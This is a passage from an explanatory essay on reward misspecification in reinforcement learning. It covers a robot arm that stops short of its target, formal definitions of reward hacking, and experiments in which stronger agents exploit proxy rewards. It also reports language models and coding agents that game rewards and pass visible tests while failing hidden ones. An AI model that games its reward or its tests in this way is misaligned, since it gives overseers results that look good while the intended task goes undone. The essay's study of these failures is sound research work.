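The usual reason for discounting, keeping the sum finite, is weaker for the arm than it seems. Standing still on the target incurs no penalty, so an arm that gets there quickly enough has a finite total even without discounting. Only an arm that keeps missing, or never stops moving, accumulates an infinite penalty. The undiscounted sum would therefore separate the accurate policies from the rest.

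Without discounting, any policy that left a lasting error would score minus infinity, however small the error. Every policy misses early in training, so the scores would not distinguish a bad policy from a slightly better one. Even a well-trained arm is likely to miss slightly. Discounting keeps the scores finite, so the policies can be compared, but it also limits the total penalty for a lasting error.

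The other reason to discount is computational. Gaitsgory and colleagues note that discounting makes each round of the standard solution method reduce the error in the estimated costs. Smaller discount factors reduce it faster, which fits the quicker learning that Engel and Babuška mention. De Brusse and colleagues add that a small factor can let a learner manage with limited data.

Perdomo and colleagues keep these benefits by changing the discount factor during training. They begin with a factor so small that doing nothing has a finite cost, which for the doubling system means any factor below one quarter. The learner improves its controller for this easy problem, the program raises the factor by an amount the current controller can still handle, and the two steps repeat until the factor reaches 1. They prove that the method produces a stabilising controller for linear systems. For smooth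 nonlinear systems, the proof covers only a region around the target.

Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) point out in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* that one version of this method is limited by its need for data, which grows with the square of the number of state variables. They reduce this need by training only on the part of the system that is unstable without control. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) adapts the gradual increase to controllers that use measured outputs instead of the full state.

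A more radical proposal is to drop discounting for tasks that go on indefinitely. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that the usual definition of an optimal policy, one that has the highest discounted return from every state, fails when the learner can represent only some policies. One policy may then be better from some states and another from others, and the definition gives no way to choose between them. The paper recommends maximising the average reward per step instead.

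By that measure, an arm that stops 0.1416 radians short scores −0.10, however much penalty it avoided on the way up. Any arm that eventually stops on the target scores zero, whether it takes a fifth of a second or a minute. Using the average would therefore remove the steady-state error from the best policy, but it would not reward speed.

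## Was the reward at fault, or the learner?

Engel and Babuška compared only two policies, so a third could score higher than both. It might brake early, as Policy 1 does, and then move slowly the rest of the way to the target instead of stopping short.

Their reward favours creeping to the target over stopping short of it. An arm that covers a given distance at half the speed needs twice as many steps, but the speed penalty per step is only a quarter as large, so the total speed penalty halves. If the arm moves slowly enough, the speed penalty is therefore always smaller than the error penalty that the movement removes. With a discount factor of 0.97, an arm that stays 0.1416 radians short from the tenth step onwards receives a total penalty of about 2.5, and creeping in at the best rate cuts this to about 0.5. The third policy, which ends on the target, therefore scores highest, followed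 by Policy 1 and then Policy 2.

The ranking that Engel and Babuška found is real, but it can't fully explain the arm's response, because a learner that maximised this return would not have left a permanent error.

### The best policy for an idealised arm

For a simplified arm whose speed the learner commands directly, a few lines of algebra give the optimal policy. Let $e$ be the distance from the target and $v$ the speed towards it. In continuous time, the total penalty is proportional to

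$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\delta t}\left(5e^2 + 0.1v^2\right)dt, \qquad \delta = -\frac{\ln\gamma}{0.02}$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor converted into a rate per second. As in the doubling system, the lowest possible total has the form $pe^2$, and it satisfies

$$\delta p e^2 = \min_v\left[5e^2 + 0.1v^2 - 2pev\right]$$

The last term is the rate at which the future penalty falls as the arm approaches. Setting the derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = 10pe$, so the best speed is a fixed multiple of the remaining distance. With $k = 10p$ for that multiple, the equation becomes

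$$k^2 + \delta k = 50$$

The error then shrinks as $e^{-kt}$ from its starting value of 1.571 radians. The equation has a positive solution for $k$ at every discount factor between 0 and 1, so discounting slows the approach but never stops it.

| Discount factor | Approach rate $k$, per second | Time to come within 2% of the target | Error after 2 seconds, in radians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.07 | 0.55 s | 0.000001 |
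| 0.97 | 6.35 | 0.62 s | 0.000005 |
| 0.9 | 4.91 | 0.80 s | 0.00009 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 2.8 s | 0.1 |

With the discount set to 0.5, an error of about 5.6 degrees remains when the trial ends, but the arm is still moving. The learned arm instead approached quickly and then stayed in the wrong place. Ending the sum of rewards after two seconds does not produce a lasting error either. Without discounting, the best policy for a trial of that length finishes about 0.000002 radians from the target.

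The idealisation leaves out gravity, the arm's inertia, the 10-volt limit and the 0.02-second steps. Gravity and inertia matter less than one might expect, because voltage is not penalised and the motor is strong. At 0.97, the best starting speed is about 10 radians per second, which the real motor can reach in just under two steps. After that, following the ideal path takes no more than about 4 volts. Solving the problem in 0.02-second steps gives almost the same rate at 0.97. At 0.5, it gives a faster rate of 1.9 per second, which leaves 0.04 radians instead of 0.1.

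The reward is partly at fault. Its speed penalty causes the delay, and a designer who wanted a fast movement might be unhappy with 0.62 seconds from a motor that can make the swing in about 0.2. But the best movement under this reward is slow and accurate, while the learned one was fast at first and then inaccurate.

### One per cent of four volts

Unlike the idealised arm, the real one needs about 4 volts to stay level. A constant voltage 1 per cent too low leaves it with almost exactly the average error in the experiment. If the voltage is 1 per cent too high, the arm has no balance point and would go over the top.

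The match with the average error is probably a coincidence, since a learned policy varies its voltage with the angle and speed. If the policy adds 1 volt for each radian the arm sags, an inaccuracy of 0.04 volts leaves an error of about 0.04 radians, but if it adds 10 volts per radian, the same inaccuracy leaves only 0.004 radians. An error of 8 degrees therefore lasts only if the policy's voltage is slightly wrong and its corrections near the target are too weak, and training has to correct both faults.

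The quadratic reward gives the learner little guidance near the target. The learner improves its voltage by following the slope of the critic's estimate, which shows how much the return would rise if the arm were a little closer. Under the best policy for the idealised arm, that slope is less than a tenth as steep at 8 degrees from the target as at the start, and it is zero at the target. The critic gets this slope from straight-line fits, and a small error in a fit would matter most where the true slope is close to zero.

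The absolute-value reward, whose slope does not flatten as the error shrinks, would help a learner with this difficulty, but it would also help if the quadratic reward had the wrong optimum. The two-thirds cut in the error is consistent with both explanations.

### The car that missed by 27 centimetres

Wang and colleagues' experiment with simulated cars comes closer to answering the question, because the learner's result can be compared with the optimum. Under the quadratic reward, a numerical optimiser scored −9.12 with almost no gap error, while the learner scored −9.24 with a gap error of 27 centimetres.

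*Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019) describes this kind of benchmark for nearly the same task. The optimiser has the car's equations, which the learner lacks. It adjusts the commands for the whole run together until the total cost stops falling.

The reward's weights explain how a score could be about 1 per cent worse despite such a large miss. The gap term divides the error by 15 metres, squares it and takes a third of the result. An error of 27 centimetres therefore adds about 0.0001 to the penalty per step, or 0.065 if it lasts for the whole run of 600 steps. The optimiser's car ends with practically no error, so its entire penalty of 9.12 comes from catching up, and a lasting error of 27 centimetres would add very little to that. With the absolute-value reward, the same error would add 3.6 over the run, compared with a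 best possible total of 19.79.

In a second task, a car had to move to the centre line of the next lane. The optimiser stopped within a few thousandths of a millimetre of the line and scored −3.80, while the learner stopped 2.3 centimetres away and scored −3.81.

These totals leave out discounting, but the learner's policy is very unlikely to be optimal for the discounted problem either. The car's dynamics are linear, so the best command near the target is a weighted sum of the gap error, the speed difference and the acceleration, whatever the discount factor. When a car holds a constant error of 27 centimetres, the speed difference and the acceleration are zero but the gap error is not, so the best policy would still command an acceleration and the car would move. The lead car drives at constant speed, so staying on target takes no effort and the penalty on effort gives no reason to stop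 elsewhere. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Lin and colleagues used, the best policy's error would fall below a tenth of a millimetre within the 60-second run.

The learner was therefore at fault in the narrow sense that it missed a better policy under its own reward. Under the absolute-value reward, the learner scored −20.30 against the optimiser's −19.79. This shortfall of 2.6 per cent was twice as large as under the quadratic reward, yet the car was far more accurate, with a gap error of only 2.9 millimetres. How much a learner's imperfection affects the final position depends on how heavily the reward penalises it.

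### The case against the learner

Weber and colleagues blame approximate policies and limited training, and add that reward design alone cannot solve the problem. Their experiments are a good test because their reward was minus the square root of the error, rather than quadratic. The square root makes small errors count heavily, so a lasting offset should have reduced the reward substantially.

They trained controllers for two simulated electrical systems, a power supply that had to hold its voltage under a changing load and a motor that had to follow a given current. For each system they trained 550 ordinary learners, using the same DDPG algorithm as the car studies, and took the best. They compared it with a PI controller, a standard industrial device that adds up past errors and so keeps pushing until the error is gone. After the transients had died down, the average scores were:

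| System | Best ordinary learner | PI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | −0.0528 | −0.0276 |
| Motor | −0.1236 | −0.0002 |

The motor score of −0.1236 corresponds to an error of about 1.5 per cent of the current limit, assuming the error was steady. Weber and colleagues report three examples of the motor's response to a new target, and the PI controller also beat the ordinary learner in those, so the learner was not giving up accuracy for a better transient. The accurate controller scored higher under the reward, and the best of 550 learners did not find an equally good policy.

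The motor result probably makes the learner look weaker than it is, because Weber and colleagues tuned the training settings for the power supply and reused them for the motor. Their broader claim about reward design also goes further than the evidence. The experiments show that a reward that punishes small errors is not enough, but in the simulated cars, changing the reward while keeping the same learning algorithm cut the error about a hundredfold.

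Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Adviser-Actor-Critic*, similarly blame inaccurate networks and poor training samples. They add an "adviser" that gives the learner a false goal, placed so that the learner's usual miss brings it to the real one. In a test on a real quadcopter told to tilt by 5 degrees, the learner reached the angle only with the adviser. This is useful engineering but weak evidence about the cause, because a shifted goal would cancel a constant miss just as well if the miss were optimal under the reward.

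### A wrong optimum and a weak incentive

A reward has a *wrong optimum* if the policy with the highest return is one the designer would reject. A penalty on voltage can produce this. Suppose the arm had to stay 45 degrees above its hanging position, and each step also cost 0.05 times the square of the voltage. Holding that position takes 2.8 volts, and a lower one takes less. The resting place with the smallest penalty per step is then about 4.6 degrees too low, so without discounting a perfect learner would settle there. (At the horizontal the effect is much smaller, because the holding voltage barely changes with the angle.)

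Discounting can also produce a wrong optimum, as it does in the doubling system and in the two-variable system of de Brusse and colleagues. In a continuous-time analysis by You and colleagues, a stable solution exists only if discounting is slow enough. They call the policy "myopic" when discounting is too fast. The idealised arm does not have this problem because it stays still unless commanded to move.

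A reward has a *weak incentive* if its best policy is acceptable but the return hardly changes when the learner leaves out the last part of the task. The robot arm's reward fits this description. At a discount factor of 0.97, the best policy for the idealised arm incurs a total penalty of about 75. An arm that follows the same path but stops 0.1416 radians short incurs about 1.5 more, or 2 per cent. Lin and colleagues trained their learner three times, because each run ended in a slightly different policy, and kept the best result. Its cost was still on average 5.8 per cent above the optimiser's over 75 starting conditions, which they called close to optimal. They used a different cost function, so the comparison is rough, but a learner with a shortfall of that size could easily miss an improvement of 2 per cent.

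Engel and Babuška describe the problem both ways. In their analysis, the return favours the inaccurate policy, which suggests that the reward has the wrong optimum. They conclude, however, that the quadratic reward gives the learner "insufficient incentives" to find policies that are both fast and accurate, which better explains the lasting error.

The difference matters as learners improve. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, separates faults in the reward from failures of robustness, such as a learner coping badly with new conditions. A learner can usually gain reward by becoming more robust, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault. A weak incentive falls between these two cases because the learner still gains by moving closer to the target. More training or a better model should therefore reduce the error, though perhaps very slowly.

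### Testing which fault it is

The usual test is to take a behaviour that is clearly better than the learned one and score it with the learner's reward. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and explains it with a helicopter that has to land with its engine off. If the learned landing is bumpier than a human pilot's, the engineer computes the reward for both. If the pilot scores higher, the learner missed a better solution, and the engineer should work on the learning algorithm. If the pilot's score is equal or lower, the engineer should work on the reward.

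For learners trained in simulation, Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* recommends checking the simulator before the reward or the learner. If the controller flies well in the simulator but badly in reality, the simulator is the problem.

Applied to the arm, the test gives different answers depending on which policy is used as the better behaviour. Policy 2 scores lower than Policy 1, which suggests that the reward is at fault, while the creeping policy scores higher, which suggests that the learner is. Ng says that the reference need not be optimal as long as it is better than what the learner achieved. Such a reference can show that the learner is at fault, since any acceptable policy with a higher return proves that the learner missed something. But a reference with a lower return doesn't prove that the reward has a wrong optimum, because a different reference might have scored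 higher than the learner's policy.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reverses the test by scoring deliberately bad behaviour. The paper compares methods in which language models write reward functions, and some of its tasks ask a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the researchers rated all nine as unnatural. To rule out the possibility that the learning algorithm simply tends to find strange movements, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned comparable rewards without any learning, so the reward itself must fail to distinguish such movements from walking. The scripts do not show that hopping backwards is optimal, since a natural walk might score higher.

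To distinguish a wrong optimum from a weak incentive, an engineer has to find the best policy under the exact return used in training, with the same discount factor and trial length, and judge it by the designer's criteria. If that policy misses the target, the optimum is wrong. If it reaches the target, the engineer can calculate the return for the same movement stopped short and compare the drop in return with the normal variation between training runs. A drop smaller than that variation indicates a weak incentive. For a machine with two state variables, such as the arm, a computer could find the optimum on a fine grid of angles and speeds. This isn't feasible for a humanoid, so the engineer has to use a good hand-made reference instead.

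Designers often skip such tests. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed how teams had designed rewards for self-driving cars. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the formula by trial and error until the learner behaved satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers examined thoroughly described the reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run, so readers of the others could not have worked out the optimum either. Adjusting the reward until the behaviour looks right can work for a particular learner, but it may do so by offsetting that learner's errors. A better learner trained later on the same formula may not make those errors, but the reward will still be adjusted for them.

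## What counts as a mismatch, and does better optimisation make it worse?

A better learner would bring the robot arm closer to its target, because the best policy under its reward ends there. But in the heavily discounted doubling system, a better learner would find the policy that lets the state grow for ever. Whether better optimisation helps therefore depends on how the reward's ranking of policies differs from the designer's.

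### Two policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

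A learner that switches from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then gains proxy return and loses true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under either reward does not count as a disagreement.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. The table lists the rewards in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

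| True reward | Proxy reward | Pair in the wrong order | Proxy returns | True returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | none | | |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen | 1 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | none | | |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone | 2 and 1 | 2.5 and 3 |

The designer can forget the kitchen without creating a wrong order, but forgetting the bedroom as well creates one. Treating unequal rooms as equal is also safe as long as any two rooms are worth more than any single room, which is true when the kitchen is worth 2 but not when it is worth 3. The designer cannot tell from the proxy alone whether this condition holds.

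The discounted quadratic reward ranks the arm's Policy 1 above Policy 2, while any true reward that increases with speed and accuracy ranks Policy 2 higher, however it weights the two. One pair of policies ranked in opposite orders is enough to make the arm's reward hackable.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues concerns *stochastic* policies, which may choose their actions at random. If two rewards are unhackable over all such policies, and neither is trivial (a trivial reward gives every policy the same return), then they rank all the policies in the same order. So no useful proxy can simplify the true reward without sometimes contradicting it.

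The first proxy in the table, which ignores the kitchen, is safe as long as the cleaning robot follows a fixed list of rooms, but it becomes hackable when the choice of rooms can be random. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a lower proxy return, 0.9, but a higher true return, 1.9.

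The general reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward thus defines a direction in the space of these visit counts, and the return rises as a policy moves that way. Stochastic policies can shift their visit counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows. Unless the two rewards point the same way, some small shift raises one return and lowers the other.

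The theorem still holds if we ignore bad policies, on the assumption that a competent learner would not choose them, and consider only those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for the set of policies that choose one action almost all the time.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent reward that is unhackable with it, provided that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts. The proof gradually changes the first reward until two policies that it ranked differently are tied. Any further change would reverse their order, but a tie does not contradict the original ranking. With finitely many states and actions, the deterministic policies form such a set. This is only modest comfort to a designer, because the theorem shows that a safe proxy exists,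 not that a particular handwritten one is safe. Learners also explore at random, which takes them outside the set of deterministic policies.

The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not strictly cover an arm with continuous angles and voltages. But the arm's reward function ranks Policies 1 and 2 in the wrong order, which is enough to show a mismatch.

### An experiment with stronger and weaker agents

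*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* was an early attempt to measure systematically how often a hackable reward leads to harm. The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars in traffic, choosing restrictions during a COVID-19 outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine flawed proxies, which used the wrong weights, measured the wrong quantity or measured over too small an area. They made the agents more or less capable by varying the size of the neural network, the length of training, the fineness of the available actions and the accuracy of the observations.

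With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. The true reward fell suddenly at some level of capability with four of those five.

The clearest case is a car joining a motorway. The true reward penalises long journeys, while the proxy rewards a high average speed, which seems equivalent. Smaller networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road because merging slows the other cars. If ten cars travel at 20 metres per second when the car merges, and nine travel at 25 while it waits, waiting raises the average across all ten from 20 to 22.5, even though the waiting car never completes its journey.

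Stopping the car is a different behaviour from merging, rather than a slightly more extreme version of it, which helps explain why the true reward fell so abruptly. Tests on weaker agents may therefore give no warning. A positive correlation between proxy and true reward offers little protection, since the researchers found hacking even where the two were positively correlated.

But the other four proxies, including those for Riverraid, caused no such harm, even though all nine are almost certainly hackable by the strict definition.

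### Does the definition count too much?

The usual objection to the definition is that a hackable reward need not be a harmful one, and even the researchers who proposed the definition call it "arguably too strict". It treats both directions of disagreement alike. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot will find that policy while learning to wash dishes.

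The cleaning robot's last proxy in the table is also harmless, or nearly harmless. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns a true return of 3. If it switches to the attic and bedroom, its proxy return rises but its true return falls to 2.5. If it keeps improving, it cleans all three rooms, which maximises both rewards and earns a true return of 5.5. The proxy's misranking therefore does damage only if the robot stops improving before it cleans all three rooms. The arm's reward is similar, since creeping to the target scores higher than both Policy 1 and Policy 2.

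Skalse and colleagues suggest two ways of relaxing the definition. One ignores pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some tolerance. The other weights each pair by how likely training is to encounter it, but nobody knows how to calculate that likelihood for a large neural network. They defend the strict version on similar grounds. Designers cannot predict which policies training will pass through, or when it will suddenly find one that scores much higher, so a guarantee has to cover every policy.

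*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more usable definition. It starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, and a proxy is hackable if a policy that is *optimal* for the proxy does so. The definition therefore ignores differences between the two rewards on policies that no optimiser would choose.

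They tested the definition on three of the earlier tasks, and also on a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and on a language model. For the language model, they used a large learned reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
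|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |

In every task, the base policy earned more true reward than the trained policy, although the proxy correlated with the true reward before training. The correlation broke down because training led the agents into situations that the base policy rarely reaches, such as cars stopped permanently on a slip road.

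Under this definition, whether a result counts as hacking depends on the base policy. Engel and Babuška's learner was a success compared with an arm that hangs limp, but presumably a failure compared with a PI controller. A learner can also do worse than the base policy only because it was poorly trained, and the definition would not distinguish that from a faulty reward. The test of the optimal policy does distinguish them, and it is close to a test of whether the reward has a wrong optimum.

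### Newer results with larger models

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) partly confirms the early experiment. In its test environment, language models began to hack their reward only above a certain size. Hacking became visible only in models that also showed, when questioned directly, some grasp of what the evaluator would accept. This resembles the sudden transitions in the traffic task, and the models' grasp of the evaluator may explain why there is a threshold.

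Longer training can do the same damage as a larger network. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language model that was trained to search for answers and earned separate points for searching, citing sources and keeping to the format. Its reward and its accuracy on held-out questions rose together at first. Later, the reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

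Other results suggest the opposite. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and favoured refusal. The other also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model, not used in the training for this task, then judged whether each output hacked the reward and whether it was better or worse than the output before reinforcement learning.

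| Reward and model size | Outputs judged to be hacking | Average change in quality (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Form only, 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | −0.98 |
| Form only, 32 billion parameters | 18.3% | −0.64 |
| With answer check, 2 billion parameters | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| With answer check, 32 billion parameters | 11.9% | +0.22 |

Under the worse reward, the largest model hacked less than half as often as the smallest, but 54.9 per cent of its outputs were still worse than before training. Increasing the model's size sixteenfold did not make the average change positive, but switching to the better reward did so at every size.

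One likely reason that size made matters worse in traffic but better here is that "capability" covers two things. The traffic agents learned from scratch, so a larger network mainly made them better at finding high-scoring policies. A larger language model also starts with better behaviour, which training has to overcome before it does harm. A separate stress test by Yao and colleagues supports this explanation, because it changed the training algorithm while keeping the model the same. The reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else, so the highest-scoring policy was plainly wrong. Of the three algorithms tested, RLOO gained reward fastest in the smallest model, and its hacking rate was 67 to 68 per cent across model sizes. GRPO gained reward slowest, and its hacking rate was 48 to 53 per cent. RLOO also did more damage to larger models' responses to harmless requests,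 but with DAPO, the third algorithm, the hacking rate fell as the models grew.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in programming agents. The agents had to write 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. They could run tests that checked each feature separately, but a hidden set of tests checked the same features in combination. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero. At the 90th percentile, the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

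The measure is a little harsh, since a weak programmer whose features fail to work together gets the same gap as one who cheats. But the case shows that right and wrong optima can have the same score. A sound program and one that merely passes the visible tests both earn full marks, so further optimisation gives an agent no reason to move from one to the other.

A flawed reward also does harm only if the learner finds the flaw. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight language models with a reward that they could cheat, and only two learned to do so. When the researchers first trained models on examples that included cheating, the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their honest performance got worse. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), capable models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on a hidden safety objective before any training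 on the tasks, and reinforcement learning did not correct this.

### Rewarding the means as if it were the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which strong optimisation turns a very small mistake in the reward into a disaster. The agent moves between three states and spends most of its time in a common state, with reward 0. From there, it can try to move to a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1, and each attempt succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the stepping stone, it can stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward $M$. The goal always leads back to the common state. The agent maximises its average reward per step, without discounting.

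The right policy keeps moving. It earns an average of

$$\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

which is 0.97 when $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The worst policy goes to the stepping stone and stays there, earning −1 for ever.

Suppose that the designer gives the stepping stone a proxy reward of 5, because reaching it is progress. Staying there earns an average proxy reward of 5, while continuing to the goal earns an average of only 1.03, because there is a long wait between visits to the goal. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the true reward. With these numbers, any stepping-stone reward above 0.99, about 1 per cent of the goal's reward, has the same result.

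The table shows an agent as its score on the proxy improves. In the first row, the agent acts at random. In the other rows, it always tries to leave the common state, and the rows differ in how often it chooses to stay on the stepping stone.

| Behaviour | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Stays on the stepping stone half the time | 1.07 | 0.95 |
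| Stays 90% of the time | 1.35 | 0.81 |
| Stays 99% of the time | 2.99 | 0.00 |
| Always stays | 5.00 | −1.00 |

As the proxy reward rises, the true reward first doubles and then falls sharply. An agent that maximises the proxy reward earns less true reward than one that acts at random.

Marklund and colleagues describe the mistake as confusing a state's reward with its *value*, the future reward that the state makes possible. In this example the stepping stone has a low reward but almost the same value as the goal, since the goal is one step away. They write a confused proxy as a mixture,

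$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V$ the value and $\beta$ the degree of confusion. (Shifting or rescaling the proxy changes nothing.) They prove that for any fixed degree of confusion above zero, however small, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one possible, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a mixture containing just over 2 per cent of value is sufficient.

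An environment is this sensitive when the agent cannot often visit states with a high reward but can often visit some states with a high value and a reward well below average. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper leaves a general version to future work. The paper's hypothetical application is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapy begins with the patient resisting a compulsion for a minute, and patients leave once they are cured. A therapist rewarded for each short success would have a reason to keep the patient at that first stage.

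Designers often add rewards for means to speed up learning, as with the arm's speed penalty. But the arm does not meet the first condition, because it can stay on its target indefinitely and receive the highest possible reward at every step. That is why a mistake in its reward made the best movement slower without changing where it ended.

### When stronger optimisation helps

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the most pessimistic case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider agents judged only by outcomes, in a world with an enormous number of possible outcomes. A random policy is then useless but safe, because causing great harm takes skill. Under these conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed proxy reward will bring about a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants. The designer would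 have to identify a great many acceptable outcomes, since most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

The basic theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad learns nothing about similar ones. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Neither version fits the arm, because knowing the penalty for an 8-degree error helps a lot in predicting the penalty for a 7-degree error. The assumptions are more plausible for an agent running software across a whole company, but it is not known whether real tasks satisfy them.

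The same paper proves that limited optimisation can be better than either none or unlimited optimisation. For any limit on how much information a proxy carries, some proxy, optimised to some strength, does better than the best policy chosen without that information. The proof does not establish where a designer should stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule for stopping early, which prevented any fall in true reward in its experiments but gave up 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average.

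Stopping training early would be the wrong precaution for the arm, because the last small gain in return came from closing the last 8 degrees.

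## Where else have robots and game players earned the reward and missed the point?

In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), Selder, Kristensson and colleagues trained simulated human arms to press buttons, point at targets and follow moving ones. This is the closest recent parallel to the 2014 robot arm. Each simulated arm started out hanging straight down, as the robot arm did, and its reward penalized both distance from the target and movement. When the penalty for movement was too large, some arms missed their targets and others never moved.

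### Arms that saved too much effort

Designers of keyboards and virtual-reality controls would like to try them out on simulated users before real ones, so the simulated users have to move plausibly. The model arm has 26 muscles and five independent joint movements. Training it once takes 12 to 72 hours. Researchers usually adjust the reward until something works and rarely report what failed, so Selder and colleagues trained more than 500 policies to map the failures as well. The reward for each step was

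$$r = w_b B - w_d D - w_e E$$

where $B$ is 1 when the arm completes the task and 0 otherwise, $D$ grows with the fingertip's distance from the target, and $E$ measures effort. The weights $w_b$, $w_d$ and $w_e$ set the price of each. People tend to move economically, which is why such simulations usually penalise effort. Selder and colleagues compared four effort models, and each failed in its own way when its weight was too high.

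| Effort model | What it penalises | What the arm did when effort weighed too much |
|---|---|---|
| DC | Muscle commands, squared | Bent and rose towards the buttons, but stopped below them |
| JAC | The same, plus joint accelerations | Rose, but stayed outstretched |
| CTC | The same as DC, plus changes in joint torque | Did not move |
| EJK | Muscle commands, jerk (changes in acceleration) and mechanical work | Reached only the lower buttons |

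In the button task, the arm has four seconds to press the one of four coloured buttons that matches a display. Selder and colleagues fixed the bonus weight at 8 and the distance weight at 1, and varied the effort weight from 0.05 to 20. At effort weights of about 2 and up, depending on the effort model, the arms tended to succeed less often and take longer. Above 10, arms trained with the JAC, CTC or EJK effort models failed the task or pressed only the button nearest their starting position. The DC model worked over the widest range of weights. Very low weights did not reliably make the arms faster, and below 0.2 an arm could learn awkward habits that persisted, such as fumbling with the red button. In the tracking task, the fingertip often stayed outside the moving target altogether when the effort weight was large.

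*What Makes a Model Breathe?* (Selder, Kristensson and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller experiment in which the penalty on joint acceleration within JAC was raised, and the arm kept its hand near the middle of the four buttons and successfully pressed only one. This looks almost like a strategy, because from there the hand was never very far from the right button and hardly had to move.

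If the effort weight is high enough, staying still must be the best policy under the reward, because the bonus is fixed while the penalty for any movement rises with the weight. Selder and colleagues did not calculate that weight. In one case, though, the learning process seems to be at fault. Without the distance term, arms trained with EJK did not move even for a bonus of 50. With it, they pressed every button for a bonus of 0.5. The distance penalty is at most 0.1 per step, or about 8 over a whole trial at 20 steps per second, which is too little to make up for a bonus a hundred times smaller. Moving was therefore probably well worth the effort at a bonus of 50. But an arm that never presses a button by accident never receives the bonus, and every movement it makes lowers its reward.

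### Stopping short again

The distance term took three forms: the distance itself, its square, and an exponential version, $(1-e^{-10d})/10$, which levels off far from the target. The table shows how much an arm reduces its penalty per step by moving closer, calculated from these formulas with the distance $d$ in metres.

| Distance term | From 50 to 40 cm away | From 10 cm to the target | The last centimetre |
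|---|---|---|---|
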